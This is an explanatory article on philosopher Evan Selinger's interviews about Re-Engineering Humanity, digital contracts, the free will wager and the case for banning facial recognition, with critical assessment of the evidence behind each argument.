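# Evan Selinger's interviews on Re-Engineering Humanity, surveillance and AI, 2018 to 2026

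## Techno-social engineering as Selinger explained it in 2018

Evan Selinger is a professor of philosophy at the Rochester Institute of Technology in New York State. He specializes in the philosophy of technology and works mainly on privacy and ethics, including the ethics of AI, according to his university staff profile, *Evan Selinger*. He also writes often for newspapers and magazines. By 2018 he had discussed technology and the human experience with David Levine in *Evan Selinger*, an episode of the Stanford radio show *Hearsay Culture*. He had also been a guest on the podcast of the academic John Danaher, as Danaher mentions in the notes to *Episode #39*.

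Selinger wrote *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018) with Brett Frischmann, a law professor at Villanova University in Pennsylvania. They ask what everyday digital technology does to the character and abilities of the people who use it. They delivered the manuscript in autumn 2017, after about five years of work, and Cambridge University Press published it the following spring. The book covers fitness trackers, satellite navigation, online contracts, smart homes and a wager on free will, and ends with proposals for reform.

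In April 2018, just after the book came out, the privacy scholar Daniel Solove published *Re-engineering Humanity*, a written interview with Selinger alone, on his blog. Solove asked four questions, about human beings, privacy, contracts and what the authors call "creep".

### Human beings, simple machines and breathing room

Solove first asked why the book was about human beings. Selinger replied that the right concept depends on the task. "Consumers", "data subjects", "end-users" and "citizens" are all useful words for analysing technology, but each describes only one role a person plays. He and Frischmann wanted to treat satellite navigation, one-click shopping, fitness trackers, electronic contracts, fake news and self-driving cars as instances of one problem, and human beings were the common denominator. Focusing on human beings also widens what can count as harm. If a technology changes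 people's habits of thought for the worse, they may have a complaint as human beings even when they have none as consumers, because they paid a fair price, or as data subjects, because their records stayed safe.

Frischmann and Selinger call the process behind such changes "techno-social engineering". Selinger defined it for Solove as the effect that the technological environments where people live, work and play have on how they think, perceive and act. He and Frischmann preferred "engineering" to "shaping" or "influencing" because engineers design tools to reach chosen ends, and because the word invites a comparison between designing an environment and designing the people inside it. The definition is broad enough to include language, clocks and schools, and they accept that humans have been engineering themselves with tools since prehistory. Calling something techno-social engineering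 therefore doesn't imply that it is bad, so Frischmann and Selinger need some way to tell bad cases from harmless ones.

In Frischmann and Selinger's account, a person behaves like a "simple machine" when a prompt sets off a predictable response without thought. To find such cases, they reverse the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and tries to tell it from a human. They look for settings in which an observer could not tell the human from a machine. Frischmann explained in The Economist's *Is Technology Re-Engineering Humanity?* (2019) that many people call technologies dehumanising, but nobody can test the charge without a baseline, which machines supply. The observer first establishes that people in some setting are acting like simple machines, and then asks whether this harms them. Often it does not, as when people follow a script to exchange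 pleasantries.

This interest in mechanical people was also the book's selling point. Frischmann and Selinger suggest a bumper sticker saying that their subject is the engineering of "unintelligent humans", not intelligent machines. The publicity summary in New Books Network's *Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger, "Re-Engineering Humanity"* begins with daily warnings about artificial intelligence "rebelling against us" and contrasts them with a "more immediate dilemma", the slide of people into machine-like behaviour. The notice for a Harvard talk that November, Berkman Klein Center's *Re-engineering Humanity* (2018), went further and advised against worrying about super-intelligent, sentient machines at all. These contrasts with AI are promotional. In the Solove interview, AI comes up only as one of the ways companies make people predictable, and the argument about simple machines does not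 depend on whether an AI rebellion is a real danger.

Solove's second question was how this relates to privacy. Selinger began with the large technology companies, which promise a frictionless life and, in his view, use AI, big data and behavioural science to turn people into "stimulus-response cogs". He cited recent reports from Amazon warehouses, where algorithms make many of the decisions and workers were so afraid of a reprimand for taking breaks that they urinated into bottles. Policy-makers, meanwhile, wanted "smart" technology in homes and transport systems, which would create a world suited to people who never disconnect.

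Such a world squeezes out "breathing room", a term Selinger took from the law professor Julie Cohen for space in which nobody is watching, judging or nudging a person towards a choice that suits someone else. It lets people start to question the procedures and plans that guide their lives and try out their own decisions. It usually requires a place that is offline or where unconnected technical systems leave gaps. Selinger worried that smartphones had already taken over many of those places, including the classroom and the hiking trail, and that networked household objects would take over more. The book accordingly calls for a "freedom to be off". This is a wider idea of privacy than control over one's data, since a person could consent to every act of collection and still have nowhere to think.

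### The "I agree" button

Solove's third question was about consent. Much of privacy practice rests on "notice and consent", in which a company publishes its terms and the user's agreement counts as permission. Selinger took the usual criticism of this model as well understood and built on it. The terms are legal boilerplate that most people cannot follow. Even a user who had the time to read them and could follow them could not negotiate, only accept the terms or go without the service. Reading them therefore gains the user nothing, and it is perfectly reasonable not to bother. The user clicks "I agree", gets on with life, and does not think about the terms again until a scandal such as the one over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

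Selinger went beyond the familiar complaint about bad bargains by considering repetition. People meet the same button on websites, phones and televisions, and he suggested that the more often they meet it, the more accustomed they become to responding automatically. Their autonomy may shrink as a result, because they keep landing in situations that deserve thought but make thinking impractical. Frischmann and Selinger see this harm even if every contract term is fair and friendly to the consumer. They compare it to herders on a common pasture, each of whom sensibly adds one more sheep until the grass is gone. In the same way, people wear away their capacity to deliberate through clicks that are each sensible.

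The authors consider two objections. The first is that people never read their mortgages or insurance policies either. They answer that a person buying insurance at least thinks about the price and a few main terms, whereas a website appears to be free, and its users give up data and accept terms they haven't read. That seems right for free services but has less force for paid ones, and the authors themselves expect people to deliberate over expensive purchases online. The second objection is that users have adopted a sensible policy of clicking and trusting courts, journalists and other customers to catch anything outrageous. The authors reply that people who say this cannot recall when they decided on it, and that a well-designed environment can leave its users with an illusion of choice. This answer is weaker, because people have many sound habits they cannot remember adopting.

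Selinger traced the design of the button to Taylorism. Frederick Taylor, an American who studied factories in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, had observers time workers with stopwatches, broke each job into small motions, and prescribed the most efficient way to do it. Output rose, and workers' own judgement counted for less. Selinger did not accuse anyone of malice. He thought it likely that the same ideas about efficiency had spread to web design, where designers study eye movements and click rates much as Taylor studied hands, although factory workers knew they were being managed. On this account, designers try to minimise the time and attention a site requires. Usability specialists count reading, scrolling, typing and remembering as effort, and by that standard a good contract screen requires little more than a click.

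The parallel is suggestive, but there is little historical evidence for it. Frischmann and Selinger looked for studies of how designers had optimised contract screens and found few. They relied instead on general writing about web design and informal conversations with designers and lawyers, and they present the Taylorist origin as a hypothesis. Their chapter also describes legal pressure to make contracting less efficient. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US appeals court found that customers who downloaded software could not reasonably have known of licence terms placed out of sight further down the page. Companies that wanted enforceable contracts then had to make the notice conspicuous. Some of what users now click through is therefore there because of court rulings, and a designer concerned only with efficiency would have removed it.

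Selinger called the repair of this system a "Herculean endeavor" and named two legal remedies, both of which add friction:

- **A deliberation principle.** Contract law already asks whether the parties acted voluntarily and free of coercion and duress. Courts would add a requirement of deliberation, which would rule out contracts that people form automatically.
- **A narrower scope for contract law.** The law of contract would concern itself with meaningful relationships, and would stop spreading into every trivial dealing with a website or an app.

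Selinger left out the book's third proposal for brevity. Frischmann told The Economist that it would cut off the hidden side-agreements through which companies trade in their users. None of these proposals gives a judge a way to know whether somebody deliberated. Frischmann later took up that problem with the computer scientist Moshe Vardi in *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design* (2025). They propose abolishing one-click contracts and replacing informed consent with "demonstrably informed consent", under which software would teach customers the important terms, check that they had understood, and keep the evidence.

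### How one habit prepares the next

Solove's last question was about "techno-social engineering creep". Selinger started from an older idea, function creep, in which a tool made for one purpose takes on others. His example was the American driver's licence, which began as proof that the holder could legally drive and became the usual way to show one's age when buying alcohol or entering a nightclub. After the Real ID Act, a security law that followed the attacks of September 2001, it also became a counter-terrorism check for flights and federal buildings.

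He then told a story about his father-in-law. Selinger had just applied for a Real ID so that he could keep flying after October 2020, and he warned his father-in-law that the application would require extra documents. His father-in-law proposed putting microchips in citizens so that nobody would have to carry papers. He did not expect this to be hard, since people were already used to being tracked through their phones. Selinger thought that many people would resist, but the reasoning interested him. The licence's uses had changed, and so had his father-in-law's idea of what is normal. Selinger used "techno-social engineering creep" to mean the second kind of change, in which technological habits influence what people expect the future to look like.

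That process feeds "surveillance creep", the gradual growth in the data organisations collect and what they do with it. People resist each extension less because the last one has come to seem ordinary. Selinger's main example was the fitness tracker in school. A school that uses trackers in physical education has good reasons, such as fighting obesity and saving pupils the trouble of reporting their exercise, but it also risks teaching them that trusted authorities recommend round-the-clock monitoring. He did not think this inevitable, but he noted that various tracker programmes do nothing to ensure that participants learn about privacy.

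Frischmann and Selinger give two such cases. In 2016 the press reported that Oral Roberts University required students to buy and wear Fitbit wristbands, which tracked whether they reached 150 minutes of raised heart rate a week. The results could count for up to 20 per cent of the physical education grade. The privacy criticism soon faded because the university had long collected the same information on paper. Frischmann and Selinger think the critics gave up too early. A student who keeps a paper journal has to decide what to record and how to present it, including whether to round 21 minutes up to 25. The wristband removes those decisions and involves an outside company.

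The other case comes from one author's family. His son, then in first grade, came home delighted that the school had picked him to wear an activity watch. In a letter, the school asked children to keep the watch on for nine days, even in bed and in the shower, without mentioning consent or opting out. The father wrote to the superintendent and called it a "child surveillance program". Nobody had called it surveillance before, and people who had seen no problem suddenly found the idea creepy. The episode supports the claim that a well-meant programme can make a community complacent. It also suggests that the complacency was shallow, since one blunt word disturbed it.

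This is a slippery-slope argument, a kind that the economist Richard Thaler has mocked as a phobia. He wants people to judge each proposal on its merits. Frischmann and Selinger answer that a good slippery-slope argument names a plausible mechanism that leads from each step to the next and explains why the mechanism deserves attention. They give the example of satellite navigation, saying that once drivers were used to a device that tracked their location, they more easily accepted apps that share it with friends. Their defence of this kind of argument is fair, but the mechanism for school trackers is habituation, and Selinger gave Solove no evidence that children who had worn trackers later tolerated more monitoring than children who had not.

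### What experiments show about unread contracts

The contract argument has the same structure, and there is more evidence about it. Its two claims are that people accept online terms without reading them and that doing so repeatedly weakens their deliberation in other parts of life.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Participants could skip the privacy policy with a quick-join option, but everyone then had to pass through the terms of service. Planted clauses in those terms allowed NameDrop to share data with the National Security Agency and employers, and to take the user's first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight per cent of participants missed them. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, repeated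 the exercise with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, a group that tends to report more concern about privacy, using terms that required users to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ".

| | First experiment (undergraduates) | Second experiment (aged 50 and over) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 543 | 500 |
| Skipped the privacy policy | 74% | 77.6% |
| Average time on the policy, among those who opened it | 73 seconds | about 70 seconds |
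| Average time on the terms of service | 51 seconds | 81.4 seconds |
| Time needed to read the terms | 15–17 minutes | 16–27 minutes |
| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83.4% |

Few people open the terms outside the laboratory either. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study of more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' sites, in which fewer than 0.2 per cent did so. This is widely known. In *Humanity's Halting Problem*, the reviewer Adam Riggio (2018) found the analysis of unread contracts in *Re-Engineering Humanity* redundant, at least for readers like himself, and noted that *South Park* had already made an episode about them.

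It is harder to say whether the people who skip are behaving like simple machines. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar, 2016), a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, quotes a student who wrote that "its a hassle to deal with a massive amount of boring pages" when the site offers something more interesting. That sounds like a person weighing effort against interest. Frischmann and Selinger would reply that an act can be both rational and scripted, which is true, but then a count of skipped policies cannot show whether users are conditioned or just busy. Some participants were clearly still thinking, since the students who refused the terms had spent about 90 seconds longer on them. Every student had to open the terms page, yet almost all of them missed the clause about the child, which is a warning for the deliberation principle because it shows that putting the text in users'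 way is not enough to make them deliberate.

The second claim, about deliberation elsewhere, has much less support. Researchers on computer security have long studied habituation, and Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, start from earlier findings that people who often see security dialogs tend to ignore them, but those findings concern a habit within one kind of dialog. *Trained to accept?* comes closest to showing that such a habit carries over. In this field experiment, 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw different versions of a consent request. The more a request resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it, and the researchers presume that the ubiquity of such agreements had trained them to do so. If they are right, the habit carried over from licence agreements to another sort of request, but one that was also an on-screen box with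 a button.

Frischmann has also tested the wider theory. Haenschen, Frischmann and Ellenbogen (2021) recruited Facebook users to change their listed birthdays to random dates, then counted how many of their contacts sent greetings and how many questioned the date. Under the theory, greetings should outnumber questions, and the researchers present their results as evidence for it. But people who trust Facebook's calendar may only be making an easy and usually safe assumption. The experiment also has no bearing on contracts.

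None of this work measures whether clicking "I agree" makes people deliberate less about a loan, a vote or a friendship. A direct test would have to vary how many such agreements people encounter over several months and then observe them making an unrelated decision. Frischmann and Selinger knew they lacked such evidence, and in their endnotes they mark the claims that still need testing as "Empirical Query". They end the chapter by saying there is cause for concern "if the postulated conditioning not only exists, but also creeps across contexts". Selinger was mostly as cautious with Solove, speaking of a "possibility" and of autonomy that "might be diminishing".

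Others have been less careful in describing the effects of digital contracts. The law professor Nancy Kim, who reviewed the book for Jotwell in June 2019, found it a compelling argument that these contracts "are actually erasing our humanity". By 2025 Frischmann and Vardi were listing loss of autonomy among the harms of repeated digital contracting, a firmer claim than these experiments support.

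## The free will argument in the 2018 podcast with John Danaher

Two months after the Solove interview, John Danaher interviewed Selinger and Frischmann together on his podcast, *Philosophical Disquisitions*, having already interviewed each of them separately. Danaher is a philosopher of law and technology, then a lecturer at the National University of Ireland, Galway. Podm8 dates the episode to 4 June 2018. The show notes in Lystn's *Re-engineering Humanity with Frischmann and Selinger* list the topics with their starting times, and Danaher writes there that the "Free Will Wager" was a highlight for him. Selinger and Frischmann set out their arguments on these topics in the book and in their essays.

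The first half-hour covered techno-social engineering, simple machines and digital contracts, and then "three important ingredients" of techno-social engineering in its modern form. These are probably the three influences that Frischmann and Selinger name in the book: people have come to value efficient means for their own sake, Taylor's methods for managing workers have spread into the rest of life, and designers find it easier and easier to build things that reward people for not thinking.

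### When a person passes for a machine

Danaher had discussed the reversed Turing test at length with Frischmann in Philosophical Disquisitions (2016). *Reverse Turing Tests* (Danaher, 2016) explains that the tester picks a property people associate with machines and checks whether humans show it in some setting. The setting matters a great deal. In Turing's original test, typed messages kept the judge from going by looks or voice, but they also made it easier for a human to seem mechanical. Some judges in such contests have mistaken people for computers.

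Frischmann proposed four properties to test. Two, skill at arithmetic and the ability to produce random numbers, mainly show how a test would work. A person who never made a mistake in a long series of sums would pass for a machine, but nobody would call that person dehumanised. The other two are common sense and rationality. Drivers who follow Google Maps past obvious signs that they are going the wrong way have stopped using their common sense. Rationality here means consistently pursuing one's preferences, which is easy to program but which people do badly. If an employer enrols staff in a pension automatically, most are too lazy to opt out, so they save as a rational planner would without having planned anything.

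Frischmann and Selinger discuss a case in which someone phoning a call centre mistook a human receptionist for a machine. Under the test, this result sets off what they call a yellow light, a reason to look closer. The receptionist was following a script, and the caller may have come to expect automated systems, so the mistake is weak evidence about the receptionist's abilities. The tester then asks whether the arrangement does harm. Receptionists need a good deal of common sense to answer unforeseen requests. A receptionist who isn't allowed to use it loses practice, and callers lose help, which would justify a red light. The light turns green if she can leave the script when she needs to. Frischmann and Selinger worry that employers will come to see a sensible reply as a luxury.

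Bryson (2016), an AI researcher, replied to Danaher's essay that computing better does not make people more like machines, because computation is as natural as physics or biology. This is a good objection to the tests of arithmetic and rationality, but it is weaker against the call centre example, where the worry is that the script leaves the receptionist no room to think.

A more serious difficulty is that the line between humans and machines moves. People once thought that playing chess at grandmaster level might mark it. As speech software improves, callers will find it harder to tell the receptionist from a machine even if she and her job stay the same, so an observer's confusion is not enough to tell whether people have declined or machines have improved. Frischmann and Selinger also concede that watching someone follow a navigation device reveals very little, since the person may be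 thinking about something more interesting. They doubt that anyone could design a proper test without knowing, or at least inferring, what the user is thinking. The reversed test is therefore more useful for finding places to investigate than for measuring how machine-like people have become.

### The digital tragedy of the commons

The next topic was how a society could end up full of such places without anyone wanting it. Frischmann and Selinger compare online contracts to an overgrazed pasture, and they extend that comparison here. In the ecologist Garrett Hardin's parable, each herder keeps all the profit from an extra sheep but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Frischmann and Selinger argue that "trillions of perfectly rational choices" about technology can likewise add up to a world nobody chose. They call this humanity's techno-social dilemma and compare it to climate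 change.

Frischmann and Selinger (2016) illustrate the path in *Utopia?* with scenes from an unpublished novel by one of them. In 2015 people staring at their phones block the pavement, and drivers sit in a traffic jam. By 2020 cars drive themselves and the traffic flows. In 2025 Google launches a headset with software that manages the wearer's movements. Each step removes an annoyance, and a person who accepted the self-driving car has little reason to object to the headset.

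The comparison with a pasture is inexact because the herder's extra sheep eats other people's grass, whereas a driver who relies on navigation mostly loses her own sense of direction. The parable works only if something shared is depleted. In their 2020 chapter *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, Frischmann and Selinger say this is humanity itself, meaning a set of ideals and commitments that each generation inherits and passes on. A more concrete candidate is the option of doing without a technology, which becomes less available to everyone as more people adopt the technology. The book comes close to this when it describes connection as "almost a practical necessity".

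Riggio objected instead to the book's talk of a slippery slope, which he thought hid who was acting and who was benefiting, and made people forget that they could resist. He saw a business model that creates new paths of least resistance and makes money from them, rather than a slope. The same objection could be made to Hardin's parable of the pasture, in which no company profits from the overgrazing. Frischmann and Selinger criticise powerful companies, but they call a simple division into "us" and "them" a trap. People buy the devices, strap them to their children and agree to the terms, so they "both herd" themselves "and get herded by others". This is fair, but it leaves open how much of the herding each side does, and the choice of remedy depends on that.

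Danaher and his guests then spent about ten minutes on whether people must "wait for a Leviathan to save" them, Leviathan being the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a ruler strong enough to impose peace. The book does not treat such a ruler as the only solution. Herders who understand how they depend on each other can agree on rules for the pasture, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented many communities that had done so. But the herders and fishermen she studied could usually see the resource and one another, and users of a global platform cannot.

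Some of the book's own remedies also require state action. Riggio pointed out that ending the side-agreements through which companies trade user data would outlaw data mining and make the business models of Facebook and Google effectively illegal. Users could not do this by agreeing among themselves, but legislatures and courts could, although technology companies would fight them. This would not require anything as strong as a Leviathan, and an authority with complete control over the technology could also engineer its citizens.

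### The free will wager

About 44 minutes in, the conversation turned to the free will wager. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can have free will if every event has earlier causes. Without trying to settle that question, Frischmann and Selinger propose that people live, and organise society, as if free will exists and matters, because civilisation and ideas of moral responsibility depend on it so heavily.

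Frischmann and Selinger compare this to the wager of Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that believing in God is the best bet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, Pascal wanted to show that people ought to believe in God, not that God exists, and he gave prudential reasons instead of evidence. The free will wager works in the same way. On the authors' premises, the stakes are roughly these:

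| | Free will exists | Free will does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Society bets that it exists** | Large gain: people use a real capacity to direct their lives, and institutions protect it | Some loss: society holds a false belief and blames people for what they could not help |
| **Society bets that it does not** | Large loss: people who could have directed their lives live in a world built to direct them | Some gain: society is right about human beings and may punish less harshly |

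Betting on free will is the better choice if free will exists (the left-hand column) and the worse one if it does not (the right-hand column). Let *p* be the probability that free will exists, *G* the advantage of betting on it if it does, and *L* the advantage of betting against it if it does not. Betting on free will has the higher expected value when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is nine times *L*, any probability above one in ten is enough. Pascal could ignore this calculation because he put an infinite reward in one cell. Frischmann and Selinger have only finite stakes, so their argument depends on *G* being large compared with *L*.

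Danaher's notes link to two philosophers, Gregg Caruso and Derk Pereboom, who would dispute both quantities. In a paper subtitled *An Argument for Optimism*, Caruso holds that people who gave up the belief in free will could keep morality and a sense of meaning, and would lose a main justification for retribution, which is making wrongdoers suffer because they deserve it. If he is right, *G* is smaller than it looks and *L* is larger, since harsh punishment does a lot of damage.

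Pereboom makes a similar case about personal relationships, where the book relies on free will most. Frischmann and Selinger discuss an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a grieving woman, Martha, buys an android copy of her dead partner. It does whatever pleases her, and she comes to find it disgusting. They argue that praise from a partner matters because the partner did not have to give it. They add that people tidy up before a human cleaner arrives but would hardly do so for a robot, which cannot think less of them. Pereboom replies to arguments of this kind that love does not depend on free choice. Parents do not usually decide to love their children, and nobody values their love less for that. The android's defect may be that it has no preferences of its own and cannot change its mind, whereas a human partner has preferences and can change her mind even if all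 her thoughts have prior causes.

Much of this dispute comes from two meanings of "free will". Caruso and Pereboom deny that people have the control needed to truly deserve praise or blame. Frischmann and Selinger define free will as a person's "situated capability" to reflect on and determine their own beliefs, preferences, values and intentions. A sceptic can agree that people have this capability and want to protect it, and still think that nobody deserves to suffer. Society could then reject retribution without building a world of programmed people, a possibility the table does not allow for.

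Another possible objection is that the wager assumes what it should prove. This fails if it means that the authors assume free will exists, because they argue only about what to do while the question is open. Some people dislike that approach on principle. When William Edwards published a similar argument in *Quillette* in 2019, the biologist Jerry Coyne complained in *More squabbling about free will in Quillette* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) that Edwards was putting the benefits of a belief ahead of the scientific truth of determinism. The objection is stronger when it concerns the payoffs, because the large numbers in the left-hand column are justified only if free will is very valuable, which is what a sceptic like Caruso wants the authors to show.

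The wager also differs from Pascal's in a way that helps Frischmann and Selinger. Believing in God does not bring God into existence, but free will as they define it involves a capability to reflect, which can grow with use or weaken without it. A society that bets against free will and designs its surroundings accordingly may therefore make its bet come true.

### Engineered determinism and the freedom to be off

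The conversation then turned to "engineered determinism", Frischmann and Selinger's term for this danger. Natural determinism, the subject of the old debate over free will, is the idea that the laws of nature fix everything people do. Under engineered determinism, other people would build surroundings that make human behaviour fully predictable and programmable. This would be objectionable even if natural determinism were true, because it would put some people's lives under the control of others. Frischmann and Selinger's main worry therefore does not depend on winning the wager.

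Frischmann and Selinger picture the end of this path with a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, and asked whether they would plug in for life. He thought they should refuse, since a good life involves more than pleasant feelings. Their version, "Experience Machine n.0", is a network of sensors and software that gradually becomes everyone's environment, so nobody is ever asked whether to plug in. In *Utopia?* they add that the cheapest way for such a system to make people happy would be to lower their expectations. They present the machine as a metaphor and say a change of direction is always possible.

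The next twelve minutes were about what it means to be self-determined. One philosopher the book discusses on this topic is Harry Frankfurt, known for the view that people act freely when they act on desires they want to have. On this view, a smoker who wishes not to crave cigarettes is less free than one who is happy to smoke. Engineered determinism is a problem for this view because an environment could also shape which desires people want to have. Frischmann and Selinger express this fear when they write that people are "being conditioned to want to obey".

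But every environment shapes what people want, and parents, schools and religions do so on purpose. Frischmann and Selinger accept this, and answer that societies have usually left a great deal undecided. *Utopia?* argues that keeping many options open for the future is generally worth more than arranging everything in the best way for the present. In their chapter in Werbach (2020), they ask for "degrees of freedom" in the environments where people live, so that those with different ideas of a good life can pursue them. They oppose environments that leave no such room. This distinction is sensible, but they do not say how much room is enough, and a strict religious school might leave less than a smart home.

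The last topic in the show notes is the remedy they propose, the freedom to be off. The book defines it as freedom from programming, conditioning and control engineered by others, and pairs it with freedom from engineered determinism, meaning free will and the practical ability to act on it. According to the 2020 chapter, both involve positive as well as negative liberties. A negative liberty is the absence of interference, such as a right to switch off a phone. A positive liberty requires the means to use it, and a right to switch off is of little use to someone who needs the phone to get to work, see a doctor or pay a bill. The book's last chapter therefore discusses changes to the systems themselves, including "air gaps", which keep one system separate from another, and network neutrality, the rule that internet providers treat all traffic alike.

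Being off can also reduce people's freedom. Danaher argues in *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy* that government by algorithm can both free and enslave people. A blind person who uses a phone to find her way through a strange city is freer with it than without it. Some people also lose more than others by being off. A professor can leave the phone at home for a day more easily than a delivery driver whose app assigns the work. Frischmann and Selinger acknowledge in their introduction that they write as white, middle-aged and financially secure Americans, and that they pay "scant attention" to digital divides.

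## Facial recognition, Ring cameras and the loss of obscurity

Someone who wants the "freedom to be off" can leave their phone at home, but facial recognition can still identify them. Selinger addressed this problem with Woodrow Hartzog, then a professor of law and computer science at Northeastern University. On 2 August 2018, about two months after the Danaher podcast, they published an essay calling for an outright ban on facial recognition.

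Hartzog and Selinger begin *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* with the technology's attractions, which include replacing passwords and wallets, instantly finding parents photos of their children at summer camp, and letting the police locate missing people. They then compare it to the Trojan horse, arguing that people will let it into their homes and onto their devices because it is useful, and that governments will end up with a tool for control. The American Civil Liberties Union and nearly 70 other organisations had already asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to the government. Hartzog and Selinger wanted to end private uses too, as The Verge noted that month in *How should we regulate facial recognition?* A Brazilian columnist who reprinted the essay in Meio & Mensagem's *A face do mal da face recognition* recommended it, although he called it radical and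 almost a pamphlet.

### What obscurity protects

The case for the ban begins with obscurity. Northeastern University's *Introduction to Identification Technologies* quotes a definition by Selinger and Hartzog, who say that information has some protection when other people would struggle to find or understand it. A stranger on a train can see a passenger's face and overhear her conversation, but usually cannot connect either to a name. What she does there isn't secret, but the effort a stranger would need to identify her gives her some protection.

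Facial recognition removes most of that trouble. A camera takes a picture, and software reduces the face to measurements and compares them with a database of known faces to find likely matches. Vox's *What Facial Recognition Steals from Us*, a video featuring Selinger, explains that this reverses an ordinary web search, because the user starts with a face and gets a name. In one demonstration, a journalist from the investigative group Bellingcat searched for the faces in a picture of football hooligans that was only about 200 pixels wide, and found social media profiles for nearly everyone in it.

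In the video, Selinger is concerned with what people do when they expect to go unrecognised. They experiment with ways of living and show different sides of themselves to friends, colleagues and lovers. He does not regard this as dishonest, and thinks a rich life depends on it. The argument extends "breathing room" from the classroom and the hiking trail to the street, where people are among strangers.

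Obscurity also protects people who have done wrong. Bellingcat used facial recognition to identify people linked to the attack on flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, and others have used it to name police officers accused of brutality. A complete ban on the technology would end these uses along with the oppressive ones.

### Why a face differs from a fingerprint

Some defenders of police facial recognition call it the new fingerprinting. In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, Selinger and Hartzog (2020) reply that taking a fingerprint requires contact, whereas a camera can capture a crowd from a distance unnoticed. Covering one's face also attracts more suspicion than covering one's hands. A fingerprint can only identify a person, while software can also analyse a face for demographic traits or signs of emotion.

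They add that the police have more faces than fingerprints to search. According to the Government Accountability Office, the FBI could scan about 640 million photographs but had only 145 million fingerprint records. The comparison is inexact, since one person may have a mugshot, a driver's licence photo and a passport photo on file. Where the pictures came from matters more. States took licence photos so that people could drive, and Clearview AI copied three billion faces from the internet without asking anyone. In *We Built an ‘Unbelievable’ (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine* (2019), Hartzog says that databases linking the names and faces of law-abiding people already exist. A government that wanted to identify people in the street would not first need to collect samples from them.

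The technology also makes mistakes, most often about women and people of colour. In January 2020 the Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young daughters for a robbery he did not commit, and held him for almost 30 hours. Such flaws are central to Stark's (2019) own case against facial recognition, which he compares to plutonium. He argues that these systems, whatever their makers intend, revive discredited categories of race and gender through the way they sort faces. He would ban the systems for almost all practical purposes.

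Selinger and Hartzog share the concern about errors, but their case does not depend on it. They think a perfectly accurate system might be more dangerous, because the authorities would find it irresistible and use it more. Better engineering therefore does less to answer their objection. Brian Brackeen, who ran the facial recognition company Kairos, told The Verge that bias was a data problem and that his company could remove it up to a point. Williams also did not want the police at his daughters' door because a camera had recorded them at a protest, and even a complete fix for bias would not address that.

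### Normalisation and consent

Selinger and Hartzog object even to harmless uses of facial recognition because those uses get people accustomed to it. Selinger told The Verge that the way to get the public to accept a massive facial recognition infrastructure is to have people use the technology all the time, and to "engineer the desire for it". Consumer products do this by making the technology seem banal. Selinger described the same "creep" to Solove when discussing fitness trackers.

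Unlocking a phone, though, is technically very different from searching a crowd, because the phone compares its owner's face with a single record stored on the device. Its connection to police surveillance is mainly habit, so the argument depends on whether people who get used to unlocking their phones this way become more accepting of police use.

Selinger and Hartzog later called the small losses "privacy nicks" and the large ones "chops". American law mostly ignores nicks because each does too little harm to count. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) traces how they accumulate. People once resisted cameras as a tool for snoops and now carry them in their pockets. Closed-circuit television, once called the "death of privacy", is now common on street corners. Facial recognition is now used to unlock phones, board passengers, take payment for groceries and help employers judge applicants.

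That history fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that people tried these things and found their fears exaggerated. Telling the two apart would require evidence that people who unlock their phones with their faces later accept police searches more readily than similar people who don't. Any such effect seems to have limits, because San Francisco, Oakland, Boston and other cities banned government use of facial recognition in 2019 and 2020, when many of their residents were already using it on their phones.

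One alternative to a ban is to require permission. Alvaro Bedoya, then head of a privacy centre at Georgetown Law, told The Verge that Illinois and Texas already required it and that the rule made "a ton of sense". Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, call consent a "broken regulatory mechanism", partly because the risks are too opaque for anyone to weigh. A fan who agrees to a face scan at a stadium cannot know who will hold the data in ten years or what they will be able to do with it. Refusing is also often impractical. Boing Boing's *Why we should ban facial recognition technology everywhere* (2019) summarised the advice on opting out as "simply stay indoors".

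Their other reason would apply even if every individual chose well. The Regulatory Review's *Facing Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) summarises their view that any use of the technology reduces society's "collective autonomy". A person who refuses every scan still lives among cameras that other people's agreement made possible. The earlier comparison with herders sharing a pasture fits facial recognition better than navigation apps, because here one person's choice plainly affects others.

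Consent rules may even speed up the process. Once customers have agreed, a company has a lawful database, and its next request will probably meet less resistance because people are used to saying yes. Hartzog, in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, argues that current American laws are "designed to accelerate a slippery slope" towards mass surveillance. His argument requires only that the laws have this effect, not that they were designed to. Consent rules can also cost companies a great deal. In January 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $550 million to settle a lawsuit over face scanning under the Illinois law.

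### Taking the case to general audiences

In interviews, Selinger talked less about obscurity and more about tactics. By 2019, Microsoft and Amazon were asking for federal regulation of the facial recognition technology they sold. In The Atlantic's *The Strange Politics of Facial Recognition* (2019), he accused them of trying to "suck out the motivation" for strong rules. Cities and states can usually set stricter rules than the federal minimum, but he said that once Congress had acted, the companies could declare the problem solved, and people who wanted more would look like extremists.

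A year later, he and Hartzog endorsed a federal bill, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2020. The endorsement is consistent with what he told The Atlantic, because the bill would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology and increased pressure for local bans by withholding some funding from states and localities without their own moratoriums.

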